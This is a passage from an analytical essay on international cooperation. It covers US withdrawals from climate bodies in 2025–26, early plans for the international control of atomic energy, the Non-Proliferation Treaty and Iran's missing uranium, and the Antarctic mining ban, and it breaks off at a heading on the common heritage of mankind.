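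This is decent evidence against the idea that nationalism explains exits in general, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risks. The definition excludes all bilateral arms control treaties and the Paris Agreement, so neither American exit from Paris counts. Leaving a timber council counts as much as leaving the League of Nations. The researchers may also have missed exits that newspapers did not report.

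The test of nationalism covers only 1975 to 2014 and measures nationalism by party platforms, so it may miss a leader who is more nationalist than the party. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas defend using platforms by arguing that states, rather than leaders, leave organisations, and that legislatures and waiting periods often stop a leader who wants to withdraw. But there are so few withdrawals a year that a moderate effect of nationalism would be hard to detect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also told the academic blog Duck of Minerva, in *6+1 Questions* (2026), that future exits may differ from past ones.

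### What an exit costs

The harm to states that leave international organisations is mostly reputational. Political risk firms tend to downgrade them, other countries sign fewer treaties with them, and they become less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The last of these does not affect the United States, which has a permanent seat. *Exit from International Organizations* reports that states leaving economic organisations suffer limited material losses on average.

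The organisation usually survives as well. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk of collapse, but the exit of a founding member did. Organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left, apparently because reform or the member's return often followed. The United States is both a founder and an economic power in many organisations, so the two findings suggest opposite effects when it leaves.

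Survival is also a low standard, since an organisation counts as surviving if it keeps three members, a secretariat and one plenary meeting every ten years. Other states sometimes leave after a powerful one does. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries left within five years, though they may have shared Britain's complaints rather than followed its example.

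### Staying in and cooperating less

A state can do a good deal of damage to an international organisation without leaving it. Pacciardi, Spandler and Söderbaum (2024), in *Beyond Exit*, distinguish four ways populist governments disengage from an institution: criticism, obstruction, extortion and exit. They compared Hungary under Viktor Orbán with the first Trump administration and found that both often used the first three and rarely left.

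A government can obstruct an international organisation without leaving it. The United States obstructed the World Trade Organization by blocking new judges for its appeals body. In 2025 the second Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that backed a plan to cut shipping emissions at the International Maritime Organization. The members then failed to agree and delayed the plan. The United States still belongs to that organisation, so a count of exits would not include this episode.

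Populists also have reasons to stay in international organisations. Kilian Spandler says in Chatham House's *International organizations must learn to live with populist challenges* (2023) that a leader whose country dominates an organisation can't easily portray it as a dangerous foreign force. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela attacked the International Monetary Fund but enthusiastically promoted Latin American bodies. *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations* describes other populist leaders who denounce these organisations in public but deal with them in private.

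Carnegie and colleagues looked for failures to pass on information, which are harder to notice than threats. They calculated what share of 252 World Bank indicators on health, energy and the environment was missing for each country in each year from 1990 to 2018. They then compared periods of populist and non-populist rule within the same country, controlling for worldwide trends, income, democracy and whether the leader was right-wing. They took their list of populists from an existing survey of the academic literature, which identifies 51 populist presidents and prime ministers.

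When a populist took office, missing data rose by about 7% of a standard deviation, or three to four more blank indicators out of the 252. The effect is small, since around 62% of the data was missing anyway, but the details fit the explanation. The increase appeared in figures that governments supply directly, with no clear increase in figures that outside bodies estimate or in non-scientific statistics. It remained after controlling for nationalism, which suggests that it has more to do with hostility to experts and elites than with nationalism. Reporting tended to recover within three years of the populist's departure.

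They also checked the accuracy of the greenhouse gas emissions that developed countries report to the UN each year, comparing them with independent estimates from a European database. The gap between the two figures was about 25% wider under populist governments, so a gap of 4%, for example, would become 5%. The reported figures were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so it is more likely that these governments had weakened the agencies that compile the numbers than that they were hiding emissions.

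The comparison is observational, and some other change could make a country both more populist and worse at statistics. The World Bank also later fills many of the gaps in the data, and it fills more of those left by populist governments, so the estimate may be too low.

In Fearon's model, slow detection of cheating makes a deal harder to sustain. Three or four missing indicators would rarely slow detection much, but an average can hide a much larger failure. In 2025 the United States did not submit its national emissions report, although it was still a full party to the climate convention. Outsiders can estimate American carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from energy statistics, but they have far more trouble with farming, land use and other gases.

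### The memorandum of 7 January 2026

Most right-wing populists in power avoid leaving international organisations outright, because doing so might make them look irresponsible. Trump's second term is an exception, as The Loop's *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism* argues. Trump had already begun withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization when, in February 2025, he ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation and treaty to which the country belonged. On 7 January 2026 he directed American agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) cites national interest, security, prosperity and sovereignty as the grounds.

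The legal change is smaller than the number 66 suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of them on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other entries outside the UN are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. Several UN entries have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. One of these is the UN University, which published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's brief and so has a stake in the withdrawals. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, defines "withdrawal" from UN bodies as ceasing to take part or to pay, as far as the law allows.

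Trump kept the memberships that give the United States the most power. The list does not include the UN itself, where the United States has a veto, the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes, or the International Atomic Energy Agency. These choices fit Spandler's point about organisations that a leader's own country dominates.

The list does include the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which almost every country negotiates over emissions and reports them. No state had left it before. The United States had already mostly stopped taking part. It had stopped paying its contributions and sent no delegation to meetings in 2025. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that the exit was a huge symbolic and political step but made little practical difference. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised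 to cover the missing contributions.

Observers disagree on whether the talks will go better without the United States. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, expects better outcomes because Trump's negotiators would only have caused trouble. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, points out that the United States often brokered compromises and thinks agreement may now be harder to reach.

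Trump also ordered withdrawal from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part in the panel, so a government leaves by staying away. In March 2025 the United States missed a plenary meeting for the first time since the panel was founded in 1988, and it missed another that October. It had historically provided about 30% of the panel's voluntary funding but gave nothing in 2025. American scientists still contribute, and 55 of the next reports' authors work at American institutions, but the US government will have no say in the wording unless it returns.

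### In and out of the Paris Agreement

The exit from the convention was in addition to a second exit from the Paris Agreement, which Trump had ordered on his first day back in office.

| Step | Notice given | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| First exit from Paris | November 2019 | November 2020 |
| Return to Paris | January 2021 | February 2021 |
| Second exit from Paris | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
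| Exit from the convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The Paris Agreement's withdrawal clause greatly delayed Trump's first withdrawal. A party can't give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and must then wait another year to leave. These four years, the length of a presidential term, kept the United States in the agreement until the day after the 2020 election, and Joe Biden brought it back within four months. By 2025 the three years had passed, so the clause could delay Trump's second withdrawal by only a year, as the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025) confirms.

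Since 2016, every change of party in the White House has led to a change in American membership of international organisations. In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation failed once the chance that a successor would keep the deal fell below about 56%. A partner trying to judge that chance for the United States would learn more from the American record than from the low average rate of withdrawal across all states.

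Leaving the convention may also make the cycle harder to repeat, because only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Barack Obama joined Paris without a Senate vote, but the Senate approved the convention in 1992, by 92 votes to none, and no court has settled whether a future president would need its approval again. Biniaz and Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, think that the 1992 vote still counts, so the United States could rejoin 90 days after filing the papers. Depledge thinks that a new vote is necessary and that there is therefore no way back. If Depledge is right, the exit creates a difficulty for sovereigntists, because a decision that takes two thirds of the Senate to reverse also binds later voters.

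### Reactions abroad and the position in late 2026

Foreign officials mostly expressed regret and said that they would carry on. Wopke Hoekstra, the European Union's climate commissioner, called the decision "regrettable and unfortunate", as Vasilopoulos reports in *United States Moves to Withdraw from UN Climate Treaty*. In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, argued that the United States had helped to create both climate treaties because they served its national interests. When Carbon Brief reviewed the decision in January, no other country had announced that it would leave the convention. This response fits poorly with grim trigger, the rule under which one defection ends cooperation for good.

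The UN expects the American withdrawal from the Paris agreement to add about 0.1°C of warming by the end of the century, on top of a projected 2.8°C, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). Much of that 0.1°C is probably due to domestic policy rather than the exit itself. Paris pledges are voluntary, so a government as hostile to climate policy as Trump's would probably have cut emissions less even if it had stayed in.

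Trump's review of other organisations continued after the January memorandum, and further exits have followed. In September 2026 the United States left the Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body that only Russia and Belarus had left before. The State Department said membership brought no tangible benefit to national security, as ETV Bharat reported in *US Withdraws From European Anti-Corruption Panel* (2026). But the administration has stayed in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, where it can negotiate directly with Russia, and is pressing for tighter budgets and less bureaucracy there, according to Vindobona's *U.S. Foreign Policy in Transition*.

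In November, 18 members of the House of Representatives went to the UN climate conference in Turkey to press for renewed cooperation. Their visit did not change the country's status, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The United States has already left the Paris Agreement, but it remains a party to the UN climate convention until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). Trump could still cancel that exit, as he cancelled the one from the postal union after receiving a concession he had asked for. But Rubio's complaints about the climate bodies seem more like a rejection of their purpose than a demand for concessions.

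## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States proposed an international body that would have owned the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. Unlike a government leaving a climate treaty, one leaving this body would have had to take mines or plants by force. The proposal never took effect. In 1968 states began signing a much more modest agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which now has 191 members.

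### Why inspection alone would fail

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants. They included David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Historians usually call their answer the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

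In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors would not work, though they, like most people, had started with that idea. Most steps toward making a bomb require the same mines, factories and reactors as generating electric power. If governments may own these, inspectors have to work out what each government intends, and other countries still have to rely on its word.

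Inspection would also take many people, including an estimated 300 inspectors for a single gaseous diffusion plant, a factory for enriching uranium. They would have to check individuals as well as meters and accounts. They would need to keep track of scientists and probably students, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. Few good scientists would want such a job, and without them the inspectors would fall behind the people they were watching and could not search intelligently for kinds of factory they had never heard of.

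Nations might cheat even if none of them wanted war. Each would be building up uranium stocks and skills that a rival could see as preparations to build a bomb, and fear of a rival's bomb would give each nation a reason to start building its own in secret.

### An authority that owned the mines

The consultants proposed making the activity illegal for nations, whatever its purpose. This was possible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful only in combination with it. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of both metals. It would also run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and only it could research atomic explosives.

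Any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what it was for. Nations and companies could still do most other research and run reactors that the consultants judged safe. Some of these would generate power from fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with other material to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants thought turning the fuel from one such reactor into a few bombs might take two or three years.

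In 1946 the United States had all its large atomic plants on its own soil, so other countries had to trust its intentions or build plants themselves. Under the plan, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to create a balance. The Authority could not defend these sites, since a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. But a government that seized the plants on its territory would alert all the others, and its rivals would have similar plants on their own territory.

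Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN, estimated that a country might make a bomb within 12 months of seizing an atomic plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Starting from nothing might take several years. A seizure would therefore give some warning, but spreading the plants among countries would put more of them within a year of a bomb. The plan's safety depended on the main rivals being able to rearm at about the same speed.

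### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko proposed

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Harry Truman picked Baruch, who had advised two earlier presidents, because he trusted him to defend American interests. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and mainly changed the provisions on punishment and the order of steps.

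The consultants had said little about punishing violators. Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for offences such as seizing a plant, with no country able to veto them. Automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The consultants had also left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only once an agreed control system was working and the penalties were in place.

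Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Under its terms, as described in a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Control of peaceful uses would be a separate matter.

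| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators | Mostly left open | Treaty penalties, with no veto | National courts, then the Security Council, with a veto |
| When American bombs go | At a stage to be negotiated | After controls are working | Within three months |

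Gromyko told a committee in July that Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Baruch's side answered, in its proposed wording for the commission's report, that a ban was essential but could protect the countries that obeyed it only as part of a full system of control. The wording is recorded in a Soviet telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946).

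The ban on vetoes caused the most open dispute. The Soviet Union had joined the UN on the understanding that the other great powers could not outvote it, and it had few allies there. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). A Soviet official could reasonably expect the same ten countries to decide on punishments.

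Baruch had a good reason to rule out vetoes on punishment, since any of the five great powers could have used one to protect itself. But punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant war, with or without a vote. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech but privately called the clause unrealistic. The clause probably lost Baruch more in goodwill than it could have added in security.

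### Who would have had to go first

The order of steps was a harder problem, because under its own plan each side wanted the other to take the early risks. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, so foreign geologists would have surveyed Soviet territory and Moscow would have handed over its uranium while the United States still had its bombs and the plants to make more. The consultants reassured American readers that if the plan broke down partway through, their country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which was what worried the Soviet government. Baruch's promise to disarm was also subject to American constitutional processes, so it depended on a Senate that could change its mind.

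Gromyko's plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had checked for a secret Soviet project. The United States was also bringing its troops home while large Soviet forces remained in Europe. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history, Washington saw the bomb as its deterrent against those forces. American engineers would still have known how to make new bombs, so the loss would have been partly reversible for a few years.

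A hypothetical example shows how both sides could want disarmament and still refuse to start. Suppose Moscow valued a world without atomic bombs at 10, a world in which both sides had them at 6, and an American monopoly at 0. Baruch's sequence required Moscow to give up its own project first and then trust the Americans to disarm, which was worthwhile only if Moscow thought there was at least a 60% chance that they would. If Washington valued the same first two outcomes at 10 and 4, and a Soviet monopoly at 0, it needed at least a 40% chance that the Soviets would keep their word to accept Gromyko's sequence. It would have needed a higher chance while it still had its own monopoly to lose.

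This is the commitment problem again. Small steps can ease it by limiting what each side risks at a time, and the consultants proposed sharing information, mines and plants in stages. But giving up the last few American bombs would have been a very large step on any schedule, because even a handful gave the United States a monopoly while no other country had any.

### Could any terms have worked before 1949?

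The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Historians give several explanations for the lack of an agreement before then. One is that Stalin, who had started a crash programme in August 1945, was determined to have the bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worked to make the Soviet position look more reasonable. A scientific adviser had warned in October 1946 that the country seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov suggested offering permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed to the offer, which did not require him to stop the bomb project.

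Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. If Stalin refused because he expected the Americans to keep theirs, then American reluctance was part of the reason the Soviets were determined to have the bomb.

There is good evidence of that reluctance. Truman would not surrender the stockpile without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what these years can teach about later technologies, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control. American forces tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the UN talks.

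Domestic politics probably narrowed the American offer further. In August 1946 Truman signed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. A treaty also needed approval from two thirds of the Senate. Most newspapers liked Baruch's speech, including the isolationist New York Daily News, which preferred an arms race but considered Baruch's plan the best one available. The paper would probably not have supported a plan that let Moscow veto punishments.

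Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail, though they warn that historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones. Their judgement is probably right on present evidence. One compromise would have put the American bombs under international guard on the day geologists entered the Soviet Union. This would have removed Moscow's best objection, but Stalin would still have had to open a closed country to foreigners and abandon his crash programme to build a bomb.

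An earlier attempt at international control may have had a better chance. The physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August about an arms race, and wanted them to approach the Soviet Union before anyone had used a bomb. Nobody yet knew for certain that a bomb would work, so the parties would have been closer to negotiating behind a veil of uncertainty. But Soviet spies were already reporting on the American project, and Stalin might have treated an early offer as another source of information.

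### A smaller bargain

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker atomic agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects plants that governments own and run. This is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected.

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that they did not want many more countries to have the bomb. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to bombs. In return, these members keep the right to civil nuclear energy,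 and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier to agree on than the 1946 plan because neither superpower had to disarm first, or by any set date. Most of the other members had no nuclear weapons and only had to promise not to acquire them, and each gained something if its neighbours made the same promise. The treaty also allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

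India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its governments have argued that the treaty is unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding most others to have them. The argument is strong on grounds of equality, but the usual reply is that India's neighbours would be no safer if every country exercised the same right to nuclear weapons.

### What safeguards can and cannot detect

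Under the NPT, a government declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. Inspectors compare records with measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect a missing "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for one bomb, in time for others to react. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs.

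IAEA inspections are much better at tracking declared material than at finding hidden plants. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites they had regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but it binds only the states that accept it.

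The NPT has another gap that the consultants would have recognised, which is that it lets a member enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. An enrichment plant is therefore no violation by itself, and outsiders again have to argue about the member's intentions. In Fearon's terms, safeguards shorten the time it takes to detect cheating, but a country can lawfully do much of the work needed for a weapon before it cheats.

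### The 1995 extension and North Korea's exit

The NPT's original term was 25 years, partly because Italy and some other non-nuclear states were unwilling to bind themselves forever. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, non-nuclear states obtained a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. But they lost the option of letting the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm.

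North Korea has invoked the treaty's withdrawal clause. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it took effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

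Members of the treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The safeguards had worked, since inspectors found a discrepancy in its nuclear declaration more than a decade before its first test. The response failed because no government was willing to risk a war in Korea to stop the programme.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were probably seven, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons. Pakistan and North Korea have since built weapons, while South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. The nine countries that now have nuclear weapons had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American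 or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

The treaty probably does not explain the whole gap. Kennedy's figure may have been too high to begin with, because he was warning of what might happen if diplomacy failed. Some capable countries had also decided against the bomb before 1968. Canada could have built one soon after the war but chose not to, and West Germany promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its own soil.

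Alliances explain a good deal of the restraint. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to abandon a weapons programme. Taiwan joined the treaty but kept working on a bomb until American pressure ended the work in 1988. In these cases the threat of losing an ally seems to have mattered more than the treaty. But an alliance doesn't guarantee restraint, since Britain and France built bombs as American allies.

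Cost is a weaker explanation. It rules out many countries that nobody expected to build nuclear weapons, but Pakistan and North Korea both built them despite being poor.

The treaty's record partly overstates its effect, because countries that wanted bombs could stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did. North Korea is the only state that built nuclear weapons after joining, though Iraq and Libya also tried. Better evidence comes from states that kept complying when it had become uncomfortable. Egypt, for example, ratified the NPT in 1981 although its neighbour Israel almost certainly had the bomb, and it has stayed in without an American nuclear guarantee. Peace with Israel and American aid may explain some of that restraint.

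Alliances and lack of interest probably account for most of the gap up to 1975, when the treaty was only five years old. The treaty's contribution has probably grown since then, though nobody can reliably quantify it. It gives governments regular evidence about their neighbours, and gives allies and suppliers an agreed rule to cite when they apply pressure.

### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) trace the final deadlock largely to one sentence, which said that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks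 on its nuclear sites.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision. He had already cut it from 13 pages to eight to seek agreement. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the cuts included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. The cuts also removed a call for a successor to New START, the US-Russian treaty on warhead limits that expired in February. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

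The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* puts more of the blame on the United States for insisting on the sentence. In both accounts, any member can block the result, a power that Baruch wanted to remove in 1946. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran also blocked an attempt to save only the procedural reforms.

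Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they can't ignore them, because each of the last three broke down over a single one. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

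These failures hurt the treaty's standing but do not change any legal obligations. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document. The loss of access to Iran's nuclear material is more serious.

### Iran's missing uranium

A 2015 agreement limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later far exceeded the limit. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities, so the IAEA says it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

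Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran barred inspectors from them. Iran agreed to a new inspection arrangement in September 2025 but ended it in November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, according to Colorado Politics' *Iran ends cooperation with UN watchdog IAEA seeking nuclear inspections* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

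Inspectors have since reached only the Bushehr power station. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. It does not know the location of the 60% stock or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. However, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

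Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack again. It says that its attackers used the inspectors' legal authority as a pretext, and both rounds of strikes did follow critical IAEA findings. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no country can suspend a safeguards agreement on its own. If one could, any government with something to hide could use this to avoid inspection.

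Iran's position resembles the Soviet one in 1946, when Moscow would have had to reveal its uranium to a stronger rival before getting anything in return. If Iran tells inspectors where its uranium is, it may also reveal targets to the United States and Israel, and neither can easily convince Iran that it won't attack them. Iran, Russia and China have asked for credible guarantees against further attack before full inspections resume, but no one has explained what would make such a guarantee credible.

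On 12 November, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the country's supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving the NPT, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. The appeal was not a formal notice of withdrawal, and Iran has told the IAEA that it will return to full compliance once conditions allow.

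## Rules written before the capability existed: Antarctica and the deep seabed

Governments made rules for mining in Antarctica and on the deep seabed before anyone could mine either place at a profit. By contrast, the United States already had the bomb when it proposed atomic control in 1946, so each side knew what it would be giving up. Mining could do lasting damage to wildlife in both places, but it would not threaten a large share of humanity, so neither case is a catastrophic risk. Both can still help show whether an early rule survives once someone can gain by breaking it. The seabed rules are being tested in this way now, but Antarctica's mining rules have not been yet.

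### A continent with seven claimants

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims, recognised nobody else's and reserved the right to make their own later. These nine countries and three others took part in Antarctic research during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide scientific programme. All twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959.

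The Antarctic Treaty freezes territorial claims without settling them. Under Article IV, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken any claim, and no state may make a new one. A state that builds a station on land claimed by a rival therefore gains no legal ground against it. This removes one reason to race for territory, though a state with more stations and airfields would still be better placed if the treaty collapsed.

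The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Soldiers may go to Antarctica only to support research or other peaceful work. Any member with a vote can send observers to any station at any time, without asking permission. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections while refusing them at home, presumably because it had little to hide in Antarctica.

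Unlike the NPT, the Antarctic Treaty has no ordinary withdrawal clause. A state can leave only after a failed attempt to amend the treaty, and no state has ever left.

### From a mining code to a mining ban

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty does not cover minerals. Its members began negotiating separate rules in 1982 and, in 1988, adopted a convention in Wellington that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. A commission would have had to agree by consensus to open an area, and a smaller committee would then have judged each application.

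The convention never took effect. In May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, refused to sign it, and France soon took the same position. An Argentine supply ship had leaked fuel near the Antarctic Peninsula that January, and the tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled oil off Alaska in March. But Hawke's treasurer, Paul Keating, also objected that Australia would give up royalties from territory it regarded as its own. This objection, based on sovereignty, helped defeat the convention and make way for a stronger rule.

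In 1991 the members of the Antarctic Treaty signed a protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It took effect in January 1998. The ban has no expiry date, though newspapers often report that it expires in 2048. Until 2048, lifting it requires the agreement of every member with a vote. After that, any of them can call a conference to review it, but a change would still need ratification by all 26 states that had votes in 1991, and a binding system for regulating mining would have to be in place first.

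The United States insisted on an exit clause. If a change adopted at a review conference has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. No party could leave this way before about 2053.

### Is it the treaty or the ice?

Ice covers more than 99% of Antarctica, to an average depth of about two kilometres, and nobody has shown that any deposit there would be worth mining. Offshore drilling would have to cope with icebergs, winter darkness and enormous distances. Countries have probably obeyed the mining ban so far mainly for these reasons.

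A modest rule is also more effective when the resource is worth little. Suppose Antarctic oil would cost $150 a barrel to produce. At a market price of $80, nobody would drill, with or without a treaty. At $160, a driller could make $10 a barrel, but the ban would still work if legal doubts made insurers and lenders charge an extra $20 a barrel. At $250, the ban would need much stronger support, and it has never had to operate at a price close to that.

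The military rules faced a harder test in 1982, when Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands, north of the treaty area, while holding overlapping claims inside it. Both had forces nearby and a strong motive to seize the other's stations, yet the fighting did not spread into the treaty area, and both governments remained members. This is better evidence for the treaty than decades in which nobody wanted to fight there, although neither side had much to gain militarily from doing so.

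Antarctic fishing already makes money, and cooperation over it has had mixed results. A separate commission, founded under a 1980 convention, regulates it by consensus. Its members created a very large protected area in the Ross Sea in 2016, but China and Russia have since blocked several others. In 2024 the members could not agree to renew a measure that spread the catch of krill, a small crustacean that whales and penguins eat, across different areas, so the fleet was free to concentrate in a few places. The overall limit of 620,000 tonnes still held in 2025, when the fleet reached it for the first time and the fishery closed early.

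Other disputes also strain the treaty system. Russian survey ships have collected data on possible oil and gas beneath Antarctic waters. Russia calls this science, which the mining ban permits, and outsiders can't easily tell a scientific survey from prospecting. China opened its fifth station in 2024, and some Western analysts worry about military uses of its satellite equipment. China and Russia have also held up Canada's request for decision-making rights, while other members have held up a similar request from Belarus. Because the treaty system works by consensus, these disputes are much more likely to block new rules than to end existing ones.

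### The common heritage of mankind

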